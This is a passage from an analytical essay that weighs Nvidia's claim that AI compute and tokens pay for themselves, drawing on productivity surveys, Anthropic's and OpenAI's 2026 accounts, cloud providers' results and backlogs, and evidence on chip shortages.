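Averages can hide companies that have done much better, and Kress named several on Nvidia's August call. She said Samsung Electronics was using Nvidia's cuLitho software to get up to 20 times the performance in computational lithography, the calculation of the patterns that chipmakers use to print circuits on silicon. This speeds up only one step in making a chip, so Samsung's chip output won't rise nearly that much. The example also doesn't support Huang's claim about tokens, because cuLitho runs a physics calculation that suits GPUs and doesn't produce tokens.

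Kress also said that the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb was investing in an AI factory with Vera Rubin chips, following Roche and Lilly, as drug research timelines shrank "from years to months". Nvidia had only started shipping Vera Rubin that month, so the new machines could not yet have shortened Bristol Myers Squibb's research. Drug companies also have to test their compounds on patients, and faster computing doesn't reduce the time patients take to respond.

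Her examples from finance were Hudson River Trading and Jane Street, which use Nvidia's machines for quantitative trading (trading by mathematical model). A faster or better model can make a trading firm a lot of money, but some of that money comes from other traders. The firm may therefore have good reason to buy GPUs even if the economy as a whole gains much less.

Kress didn't say how much money any of these customers had earned or saved. She said AI tools had already made Nvidia's own engineers more productive, but didn't say by how much. The company expected its operating expenses to grow by a little over 50% in the fiscal year, partly because of greater use of these tools.

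### Can national statistics detect AI?

In November 2026, the Bank of England considered AI as one of three possible explanations for why output per worker in Britain had picked up since early 2024. Companies in its regular survey estimated that AI had raised their productivity by about 0.5% over three years, according to *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026). The Bank converted this into 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of growth a year since early 2024 and called the rise modest. Heaton, who advises businesses on technology, says a 0.5% gain means that a team that used to handle 200 jobs a month can now handle 201.

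Yotzov and colleagues took their British figures from the same survey, which showed a gain of less than 0.3% around the turn of the year. If the two estimates are comparable, the gain that British companies report nearly doubled in less than a year. It is still small, but it is rising, as Huang would predict.

US companies increasingly credit AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), but AI's effects are not clear in the aggregate data. Productivity changes for many other reasons, so an AI effect of a tenth of a percentage point a year would be very hard to detect.

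Some economists instead estimate the effect from individual tasks, often by multiplying the share of the economy that AI affects by the average cost saving. If AI cut costs by 15% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity would rise by 0.75%. Yotzov and colleagues cite two estimates for the United States. Acemoglu, who used this method, expected a gain of at most 0.66% over ten years. Briggs and Kodnani expected 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year for ten years, which would add up to about 16%.

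Acemoglu's maximum, the most cautious forecast, is less than 0.07 percentage points a year if spread evenly. The gain that British companies already report, according to the Bank of England, is about twice that and about a tenth of what Briggs and Kodnani optimistically expected. The comparison is loose because the estimates cover different countries and Acemoglu's measure of productivity accounts for capital as well as labour.

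### Are the gains hidden or just small?

A gain of 20% or 30% on a task can easily shrink to less than 1% across a company, because most people use AI for so little of their work. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed American employees, who used AI for an average of about 1.8 hours a week. If AI made people 30% more productive during those hours, output over a 40-hour week would rise by about 1.4%. This estimate is rough, because an hour spent directing an agent may replace many hours of work. But limited use explains most of the difference between the studies of tasks and the surveys of executives, without any need to assume hidden gains.

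Even so, 1.4% is several times the 0.29% that executives reported, and delay may explain some of the remaining gap. In an earlier version of their paper, Baslandze and colleagues found that executives perceived larger gains than the researchers could measure, probably because the extra revenue had not yet arrived. Similarly, companies bought computers for years before national productivity figures improved. The executives in the four-country survey also expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, about five times what they reported for the previous three. They have a good record of predicting their own sales a year ahead, but they may not be able to predict the effects of a new technology.

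If delay is the explanation, reported gains should grow as companies become more experienced with AI, and the British figures did grow. But they would also have grown if companies had started using AI more, or if the models had improved. Any of these explanations would be good news for Huang, but only delay would mean that past spending on AI had already bought benefits that companies have yet to record.

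When an engineer spends an extra day reviewing an agent's code, the company pays for that day, so the gain is smaller than the speed of the writing suggests. Review time is sometimes offered as another reason why gains don't show, but it reduces the gains rather than hiding them. Chen and Stratton's results therefore support the view that the gains are small, at least until companies find cheaper ways to check the work.

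Competition can also lead companies to pass gains on to customers. If every accounting firm needs 10% less time for an audit and cuts its fees to match, the firms are no more profitable, but their clients are better off. This could explain why AI doesn't raise many companies' profits. It doesn't explain weak national productivity figures well, because statisticians try to adjust for prices and would count the extra audits per accountant. Yotzov and colleagues likewise defined productivity as the volume of sales per employee, although busy executives might well have answered in terms of money.

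National figures can miss some savings, however. Nearly a third of respondents to McKinsey's survey said their organisations had decided against buying a software product or feature because they could build it themselves with agentic coding tools. This saves the organisation money, but measured output may not rise because the software company loses a sale.

The evidence suggests that AI's gains are real and growing but still small for most companies. There may be some larger gains that nobody has measured yet, but researchers have found small gains in good part because people use AI little and spend a lot of effort checking its output.

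Small productivity gains can be worth paying for if the price is also low. In a company with annual sales of $200,000 per employee, a 0.5% rise in productivity brings in another $1,000 per employee. Some of that goes on materials and other costs, but a $20-a-month AI subscription costs only $240 a year, so it could easily pay for itself.

The heaviest users need far larger gains to break even. The top 1% of spenders on Ramp were paying about $86,400 a year per employee. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, AI would have to raise that engineer's output by about 29% to cover the bill. Chen and Stratton ruled out an average increase in finished software even half that large. Some heavy spenders may be much better than average at using agents, and others may use the tokens in products they sell. The rest would have good reason to cut their spending, as the group as a whole did in August.

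## Do the companies that sell AI make a profit on it?

The accounts of the labs that sell tokens are the best test of Huang's claim that tokens are profitable. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, nearly broke even on its operations, while OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. Both may still have made a profit on the tokens they sold.

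### From a profitable token to a loss

Profit on the tokens served is revenue minus only the cost of the computing used to answer paying customers. Gross profit also subtracts other direct costs, such as payment fees. Operating profit further subtracts the cost of training, the cost of serving free users and all other running costs. Net profit also accounts for interest, tax and changes in the value of what the company owns or owes.

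An invented lab with revenue of $100 million might have these accounts:

| | Amount | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from tokens and subscriptions | $100 million | |
| Computing for paying users | $40 million | $60 million (profit on tokens served) |
| Payment fees, support, resellers' commissions | $10 million | $50 million (gross profit) |
| Computing for free users | $15 million | $35 million |
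| Training and research | $40 million | −$5 million |
| Staff, marketing, offices | $20 million | −$25 million (operating loss) |
| Interest, tax, revaluation of debts | $5 million | −$30 million (net loss) |

The lab keeps 60 cents of every dollar of token revenue but still loses money. Its gross margin is 50%, but it would fall to 35% if the lab counted spending on free users as a direct cost, even though the business itself would be the same.

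If paid sales doubled and the costs below gross profit stayed the same, the lab would make an operating profit of $25 million. If it also had to double its training and research to keep those customers, it would lose $15 million.

### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1* (2026) on 26 October to register the sale, and added results for July to September a week later. Revenue for those three months was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

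Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investor-research company, gives enough figures from the filing to work out the earlier quarters as well.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | +$1.0 billion |
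| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | −$0.6 billion |

Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute bill by $4.3 billion, so about 80 cents of each extra dollar went to compute. Anthropic mainly blamed computing bought on short contracts, which cost much more than capacity under its multi-year deals. It spent about $5 billion on this short-term computing, roughly half the quarter's compute bill, and would have broken even if it had paid 12% less for it.

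The loss also includes a non-cash charge of about $2 billion for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. The company prefers an adjusted margin that also excludes employees' pay in shares. That margin was 15%, down from 19% the quarter before. The 8% figure is fairer, because paying employees in shares reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company.

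In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute and took in $2.5 billion in revenue. In the same months of 2026, it spent $18.8 billion and took in $33.2 billion. Compute fell from 172% of revenue to 57%, even with the expensive third quarter.

### The $23 billion net loss

Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar financing. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, the right to its shares became worth more, and accounting rules treat that increase as a cost even though Anthropic paid no cash. The same thing happened in 2025, when a $34 billion accounting charge made up most of a $42 billion loss, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026).

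These charges are one reason people disagree about whether the company is profitable. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, cited the $42 billion loss and wrote that anyone who thought Anthropic was profitable was crazy. He argued that the company was feeding the press claims of profit based on accounting methods it would not define, and that it would not make those claims in writing. Within a month, Anthropic did make the claim in writing, when it reported its second-quarter operating profit in its filing.

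Anthropic's results for the first nine months of the year are better described as roughly breaking even than as either profitable or losing $104 billion, its net loss for the period. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called the company profitable, pointing to a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Cash flow from operations had reached $6.6 billion by the end of September, which shows that customers' payments were covering the bills. But that figure leaves out pay in shares and money spent on building data centres, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.3 billion over the nine months.

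### What Anthropic earns on a token

Gross margin would be a closer test of Huang's claim, but Sacra warns that comparing Anthropic's revenue with its compute expense doesn't establish that margin, because the expense includes training and research as well as serving customers. The comparison does give a rough lower limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion. If all the compute expense had gone on serving customers, 45% of revenue would have been left. Excluding training and research would raise that figure, and including direct costs other than compute would lower it.

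Outside estimates differ widely. Before the accounts became public, PitchBook (2026), a company that sells data on private firms, estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. That estimate now looks low, because 52% of that quarter's revenue was left after all compute costs. PitchBook could still be right if commissions to the cloud companies that resell Claude were large.

Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* cites the highest figure, an 85% margin. That margin can't include all compute costs. If it is the margin on serving paying customers in the first half of the year, serving them cost about $2.4 billion, and nearly three quarters of the compute bill went to training, research and other uses.

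The gap between 44% and 85% matters to investors. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May required a gross margin of 40% to 50%, and that a margin below 35% would reduce that value by at least 70%. The gap matters less for Huang's claim, because even at the lowest estimate, Anthropic sells its tokens for well over what they cost to produce.

### $895 billion of promises

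Anthropic's accounts for the quarter don't yet include most of what it has agreed to buy. It has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and about $447.5 billion before 2031. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments.

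At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, about a fifth of what it must pay out in a year. Usage charges, which vary with how much customers use, made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that those customers can leave at any time, and warns of heavy pressure on margins if demand slows.

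If revenue stayed at the third quarter's level, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion over the next year. That is slightly less than its committed payments, even before staff costs. To keep compute at 58% of revenue, it would need to take in about $120 billion. This calculation treats every payment as a cost of that year, although some may buy equipment that lasts longer. Sacra estimates that annualised revenue had already reached $80 billion by the end of October, so $120 billion seems achievable even if growth slows. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

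The later years are harder to judge. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the commitments average about $116 billion a year. At the same ratio, Anthropic would need $200 billion of annual revenue to cover them. PitchBook assumed much more, between $345 billion and $450 billion in 2030, in its calculation for the $965 billion valuation. Anthropic could therefore fall far short of the revenue PitchBook assumed and still pay for its computing. But it will probably sign more contracts, which Mowshowitz expects it to need.

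Long contracts also protect a lab against a shortage of computing capacity, which would cut its margin or force it to turn customers away. In the third quarter, Anthropic had to rent capacity at high prices because it had bought too little in advance. It has greatly increased its commitments to avoid another shortage, but this raises the risk of paying for idle machines.

### What OpenAI has told its investors

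OpenAI's accounts aren't public. PitchBook notes that OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026. Its third-quarter figures come from information it gave investors, which journalists then obtained. For example, The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that revenue grew by nearly 50% from the previous quarter, citing a person familiar with the matter.

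The *Wall Street Journal* obtained the profit figures from investor documents, and the Chinese financial site 金融界 summarised them in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, but fell from 150% of revenue to 109%. These losses exclude pay in shares, which cost another $2.6 billion in the third quarter. With that included, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for each dollar of revenue.

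Revenue rose by about $3.3 billion, and costs rose by about $4.1 billion on the same adjusted basis. Each new dollar of revenue came with about $1.25 of new costs. That is better than the second quarter's average of $2.50 in costs per dollar of revenue, but the growth still lost money, unless much of the new spending was on training that will pay off later.

Leaked figures can be significantly wrong. Mowshowitz records that Bloomberg reported an adjusted operating margin of 11% for Anthropic's third quarter before the company published its results, and the filing then showed 15%. With an error of that size, OpenAI would still be making a loss, because its adjusted margin was more than 120 percentage points below Anthropic's.

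Free users probably explain part of the difference. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, and OpenAI has to produce tokens for those who pay nothing. It began showing them advertisements in February, and in August it said that advertising was on course to bring in $1 billion a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). That is less than a dollar per weekly user. Business customers look more promising. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that its business sales had doubled in the third quarter and made up more than half of revenue.

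### The news of early December

On 3 December the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was falling behind its sales target for the fourth quarter. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, and it had expected nearly 20% more (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*). The newspaper attributed the shortfall to slowing demand from both businesses and consumers. A source told CNBC that OpenAI still considered its broader trends strong.

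Landymore writes that OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. If OpenAI calculated its October and November figures the same way, revenue barely grew between them. But $50 billion is about 25% more than its annualised third-quarter revenue, so sales had not fallen, though OpenAI missed an ambitious target.

Nvidia's shares fell almost 8% the next day, and those of CoreWeave, which rents computing to OpenAI, fell 12%. Investors also had another reason to sell Nvidia, as the news site Semafor had reported that Nvidia would probably miss the deadline for its own quarterly filing. Shares of Anthropic, which had gone public in November, rose 4%. That rise fits OpenAI losing ground to a rival better than it fits weakening demand for AI, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

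A slowdown is more dangerous for OpenAI than for Anthropic because OpenAI depends on new money from investors. Deutscher also reports that OpenAI had cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. If OpenAI used up cash at the same rate as its adjusted losses, $20 billion would last less than six months. It could last longer, because losses and cash spending are not the same.

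### Is training an investment?

Much of the argument over the labs' losses is about how to account for the cost of training. US companies generally have to deduct research and development spending from profit as they spend the money, so a lab that trains a model this year and sells it next year reports the cost before the income. People who see training as an investment compare each model's cost with what that model later earns. Sceptics reply that labs have to replace their models so often that training is as much a running cost as electricity.

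In an invented example, each model earns gross profit of twice its training cost over one year and is then obsolete. The lab triples its training budget every year until the fourth, when it keeps the budget flat.

| Year | Gross profit from last year's model | Cost of training the next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $3 billion | −$1 billion |
| 3 | $6 billion | $9 billion | −$3 billion |
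| 4 | $18 billion | $9 billion | +$9 billion |

Every model in the table is a good investment, yet the lab's losses peak just before it becomes very profitable. If rivals caught up in half the time, each model would earn only what it cost. The lab would again lose money for three years, but in the fourth it would only break even. An outsider could hardly tell the two cases apart from the losses alone during the first three years.

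Treating training as an investment would change when a lab records the cost, but not the total. If a lab spends $9 billion every year on models that last a year, it records a cost of $9 billion a year under either method. Treating training as an investment makes a lab look more profitable only while its training budget is growing. Whether the lab makes a profit depends on how much each model earns before it goes out of date, and on whether the lab can ever stop raising the budget without losing its customers.

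Anthropic's own statements favour the sceptics on the second point. According to Mowshowitz, its core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it says it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company in that position can't treat training as optional. Leaked figures collected in *Private Company Research Note* put its 2025 gross margin at 40% and its spending on training at $4.1 billion. On revenue of $4.6 billion, gross profit would have been about $1.8 billion, less than half of what it spent on training.

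But even if a lab never stops paying for training, its revenue can grow enough to cover the cost. Anthropic's total compute bill, including training, roughly quadrupled between the first nine months of 2025 and the same period of 2026, while its revenue grew thirteenfold. The company broke even while still training new models, which is evidence against the view that training will always use up a lab's revenue. However, it has broken even for only a few quarters, and the third quarter was worse than the second. It seems right to count training as a running cost when testing Huang's claim. On that basis, Anthropic roughly breaks even on its tokens, while OpenAI loses money on its own.

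### Cheaper models that anyone can run

Labs can pay for training only if they charge well above the cost of serving a token, and open-weight models make that harder. The weights are the numbers that training sets inside a model, and some developers let anyone download them. Other companies can then run the model and sell its tokens without paying to train it. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, released Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, in July 2026. Sacra reports that American hosts such as Fireworks offer it on machines in the United States and keep no customer data, which removes one reason for businesses to avoid Chinese models.

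Suppose a lab and a company that hosts open models each spend $1 to serve a million tokens. The hosting company can charge $1.25 and make a profit. The lab charges $4 because it needs the other $3 for training, research and staff. If competition pushes the lab's price down to $2, it keeps $1 per million tokens instead of $3, so it has to sell three times as many tokens to raise the same amount.

Anthropic has so far given up much less than this. It estimated that lower prices for new model versions and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is about 3% of what revenue would otherwise have been, but slightly more than the quarter's operating loss. Customers were also still paying more for better models. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, five times as much as its Sonnet 5.5.

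Some of the strongest pressure comes from other closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. OpenAI cut prices to win business customers, and Google can serve its models on chips it designed, which may cost it less. Companies often use models from several labs and move work between them. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a product for lawyers. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a similar decision by one of them would hurt the company.

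Open models also let large customers stop buying from the labs altogether. The maker of Cursor, a popular programming tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on one of Moonshot's open models. The 3.6% of businesses on Ramp that used open and Chinese models suggests that few companies had done so by September. But that count may leave out the thousands of businesses that a single software company can serve with a product built on an open model.

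Kress answered on Nvidia's August call that adoption of both closed and open models was "skyrocketing" and that Nvidia's chips run all the leading ones. Growth in both helps Nvidia, which can sell GPUs to Fireworks as well as to the companies that supply Anthropic. It helps the labs that sell closed models much less, because their prices can fall even as their sales grow, and a customer who moves from Claude to Kimi may use just as many Nvidia chips while paying Anthropic nothing.

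## Does revenue rise when a company adds compute?

Seven months before Huang's August statement, OpenAI published the figures that best fit his slogan. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, reported the company's computing capacity alongside its annualised revenue for three years and wrote that its ability to serve customers "directly tracks available compute". Dividing revenue by capacity gives revenue per gigawatt.

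| | Compute | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 gigawatts | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

The ratio barely moved while revenue grew tenfold. The figures are rounded, so 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, which would put that year's ratio anywhere between $8 billion and $13 billion per gigawatt. Friar also doesn't say whether her gigawatt figures are year-end totals or averages, which matters because the company triples in size every year. Even so, revenue tracked compute closely, and each gigawatt OpenAI added in 2025 came with nearly $11 billion of new annualised revenue.

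However, the fit depends on measuring compute in gigawatts. Newer chips and better software produce far more tokens from the same electricity. If OpenAI's output per gigawatt tripled between 2023 and 2025, its capacity to produce tokens grew about 28-fold while its revenue grew tenfold. Revenue per gigawatt would then have stayed level only because OpenAI earned less from each token, gave more tokens away or used more of its machines for research. Gigawatts have also become more expensive. Huang said on Nvidia's August call that a gigawatt of data centre cost about $30 billion five years ago and costs twice that now, so the same $10 billion in annual revenue is a worse return on a new gigawatt than on an old one.

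### OpenAI in 2026

If OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled for a third time, it would reach about $60 billion by the end of 2026. At the end of November it was $50 billion, and the company had expected nearly 20% more by then. If OpenAI's compute has tripled again, to 5.7 gigawatts, revenue per gigawatt has fallen to about $8.8 billion. Revenue per gigawatt would be unchanged if OpenAI had only about 4.8 gigawatts, two and a half times what it had in 2025.

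Revenue also grew unevenly during the year. Sacra puts it at $5.7 billion in the first quarter, $6.7 billion in the second (up 18%) and about $10 billion in the third (up nearly 50%). Data centres open in large blocks, so OpenAI's capacity could have grown in the same uneven way. But OpenAI was also cutting prices and winning business customers that summer, and either could explain the third-quarter jump at least as well as new machines could.

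### Anthropic earns more from the same spending

Anthropic's accounts show that its revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from 57 cents in the first nine months of 2025 to $1.77 in the same months of 2026. More spending on compute therefore can't explain the whole rise in revenue, unless each extra dollar brought in far more than the dollars before it.

| 2026 | Growth in revenue on the previous quarter | Growth in compute bill | Revenue per dollar of compute |
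|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | | | $1.38 |
| Second quarter | 147% | 65% | $2.07 |
| Third quarter | 47% | 77% | $1.72 |

The second quarter fits a literal reading of Huang's claim least well. Anthropic's revenue grew more than twice as fast as its spending on compute, presumably because more customers wanted its models and it used more of its machines to serve them. In the third quarter, spending on compute grew faster than revenue, but this overstates the growth in Anthropic's compute because the company rented expensive short-term capacity. Spending can also understate growth in compute, because a dollar spent on newer chips usually buys more computing.

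A lab's total compute is an imprecise measure here because it combines two uses. Machines that answer customers bring in revenue the same day, while machines that run experiments bring it in later, if the experiments lead to a better model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to follow how labs allocate their compute. With a few years of such figures, an outsider could compare revenue with only the compute that serves customers.

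### Cloud revenue is growing faster

The cloud companies are a better test of one part of the claim because they sell computing itself. Kress said in August that the hyperscalers' latest results showed that "more compute drives more revenue", and Huang added that their revenue goes up whenever they install Nvidia's machines. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) compares their third-quarter results, which were even stronger.

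| | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Growth in a year | Operating profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $46.0 billion | 39% | 39%, up from about 35% |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% | Not reported separately |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | 36%, up from about 24% |

Synergy Research Group estimated that customers spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the quarter, 55% more than a year earlier. That was 17% more than the $143 billion spent in the previous quarter, when AWS had already grown at its fastest rate in 18 quarters, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Vs. Google Cloud Earnings Q2 2026 Face-Off*.

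A cloud company can also grow by taking customers from its rivals, and Google did some of this. Its market share rose from 13% to 16% in a year, while Amazon's fell from 29% to 26%. If Google had kept its old share, its cloud infrastructure sales would have grown by about 55%, the same rate as the market. Roughly 60% of its actual increase therefore came from market growth and 40% from gains in share. The industry's overall growth of about 55% is too large for competition between cloud companies to be the main explanation.

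The wider profit margins support Huang as well. A company that has installed too many machines usually has to cut prices to fill them, and its margin shrinks. AWS and Google Cloud added a great deal of capacity and still kept more of each dollar of revenue than the year before. (Depreciation on the newest machines has barely begun, which flatters these margins.)

It is harder to say how much revenue each unit of added compute brought in. Gerut (2026) reported in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, more than doubled its quarterly capital expenditure in a year, from $24 billion to $51.4 billion. Cloud revenue also doubled, but much of the third-quarter spending paid for buildings and machines that will start work later, and some of those machines will serve Google's own search engine and video site. Google also designs many of its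 own AI chips, so its success is evidence that compute brings in revenue, but not that the compute has to be Nvidia's.

### Two trillion dollars of backlog

Kress put the cloud industry's backlog at more than $2 trillion, which seems to settle the question of demand, since customers have already signed for the capacity. At the third quarter's rate of sales, the backlog would take about three years to fulfill. She didn't break it down by customer, but the labs' commitments roughly show how much of it depends on them.

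Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That equals up to 45% of the cloud companies' backlog, but Anthropic's actual share is lower because some of the money will go to other suppliers and Anthropic may have signed some of the contracts after August.

For OpenAI, the nearest figure is Kress's statement that its existing and planned commitments came to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia's machines. A cloud company that builds a gigawatt for $60 billion and rents it to OpenAI has to collect at least that much to break even, so 12 gigawatts would imply contracts worth about $720 billion. This is also too high as an estimate of OpenAI's share of the backlog, because some of the 12 gigawatts are only planned, some are older and cheaper, and at least one large site will reach OpenAI through a partnership between Nvidia and SoftBank Energy. But even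 after large deductions from both sums, the two labs could plausibly account for half the backlog.

That makes the backlog weaker evidence of demand from people who use AI. At the end of September, Anthropic had promised its suppliers about $65 for every dollar its customers had contracted to pay it. The ratio exaggerates the risk, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage charges. But a large part of the $2 trillion still reflects how much the labs expect to sell, and if they sell less, the cloud companies will have contracts with customers who can't pay.

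The money is also slow to arrive. Only about 8% of what Anthropic has promised is due in the 12 months after September. If the whole backlog followed that schedule, about $156 billion would become revenue within a year, less than the industry sold in the third quarter. Ordinary companies sign shorter contracts, so the actual figure should be higher.

Some of the backlog may also be counted twice. Kress said hyperscalers were renting capacity from neoclouds to supplement their own. When a hyperscaler promises a lab 100 megawatts and rents that capacity from a neocloud, both companies have a contract for the same machines.

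### Does compute cause the revenue?

Suppose a lab releases a much better model and twice as many customers want it. The lab rents twice as many machines, serves everyone and doubles its revenue. On a chart, compute and revenue rise together, as in Friar's table. But the extra machines would have stood idle if the model hadn't improved. If the lab had improved the model without renting more machines, it would have had to turn customers away or raise its prices. The chart would look the same whether the model or the machines caused the growth, and in this case the lab needed both.

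Companies also buy compute because they expect to sell more. Friar wrote that OpenAI commits capital "against real demand signals", so its compute depends on expected revenue at least as much as its revenue depends on compute. Amazon is doing the same over a longer period. It has agreed to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by about July 2028, and Matt Garman, who runs AWS, believes AWS's revenue can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If he is right, AWS's revenue and its stock of GPUs will rise together, but AWS will have forecast the growth before installing the GPUs.

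Elsewhere in her article, Friar says OpenAI firmly believes that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster. This causal claim is the right one to make because it concerns what would have happened with more machines and the same models, but her three pairs of numbers can't test it. A test would need a case in which capacity changed for a reason unrelated to demand, such as a data centre that opened a year late because the power company was slow to connect it. If the lab's sales stalled during the delay and picked up as soon as the site opened, compute had been holding them back.

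### Better methods instead of more machines

Better models could explain why Anthropic's revenue outpaced its compute bill. Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, published some of the company's data on model training on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that models' abilities have grown in recent years mainly through algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of building and training models that get more out of the same amount of computing. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, including some that were the best available at the time.

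That number is small for a company of Anthropic's size. If a GPU performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 10²⁶ calculations take about 28 million GPU-hours. Even at $5 an hour, well above the cost of owning one of Nvidia's newest GPUs, they cost about $140 million. Anthropic spent 70 times as much on compute in the third quarter alone. Most of its compute must therefore go to serving customers and to the experiments that come before a final training run.

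Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites Kaplan's data on three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. They were almost equally good at predicting text after the initial stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. This stage also uses compute, but the gain did not come from a larger initial training run.

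Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which require compute. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish similarly said the same day that much of the recent improvement came from algorithms and not only from added compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that progress could speed up further without much larger training runs as AI takes over more of the research.

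The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to separate the two influences. METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a lab whose researchers get more done with AI has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Once he counts that extra compute separately, AI's share falls below half. He uses a model in which progress depends on both inputs:

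Pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling compute alone speeds up progress by about 37%, while doubling both inputs doubles the pace. In this model, research compute does produce better models, but with sharply diminishing returns unless the lab also has more ideas to test. A lab buys much of this compute because its existing models have become more useful, so better models also lead to more compute.

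None of these three was writing about revenue, and a better model may fail to sell. But if models improve mostly because of better methods, and better models attract customers, a rival with as many GPUs as Anthropic but worse methods shouldn't expect to match its sales.

### Are the chips scarce?

Nvidia says it cannot meet demand. Its customers' forecasts imply that its revenue would double in fiscal 2028, but it expects to deliver 70% growth, which leaves a gap of about $127 billion. Huang said his entire supply chain was "running flat out", and Kress expected supply to remain the bottleneck until at least the end of that fiscal year.

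Nvidia has an interest in telling customers that its products are hard to get, but it wouldn't invent a shortage that lowers its own profit, so the effect on its costs is more convincing evidence. Memory chips have become so expensive that the company expected its gross margin to fall from 75% to between 71% and 72% by the end of fiscal 2027. On quarterly revenue of $130 billion, that fall would reduce gross profit by about $4.5 billion. Nvidia was raising its own prices to recover part of this. Kress attributed the memory shortage largely to the building of AI data centres.

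The cloud companies describe the same shortage. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that the three largest are all short of capacity. Hyperscalers also rent from neoclouds, which suggests a shortage, since a company with idle machines would have little reason to pay a competitor for more.

However, customers' forecasts are an unreliable measure of a shortage, because a shortage gives customers a reason to exaggerate. Nvidia expects to deliver about 85% of what its customers say they want. A buyer that needs 100 racks and expects to receive 85% of its order will ask for 118. If every customer padded its forecast this way, supply would meet real demand, and Nvidia would still see a gap of $127 billion. Buyers may also place the same order with two suppliers and cancel whichever comes later, or order in 2027 what they need in 2028. Huang's announcement that supply would be short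 for more than a year could have encouraged this.

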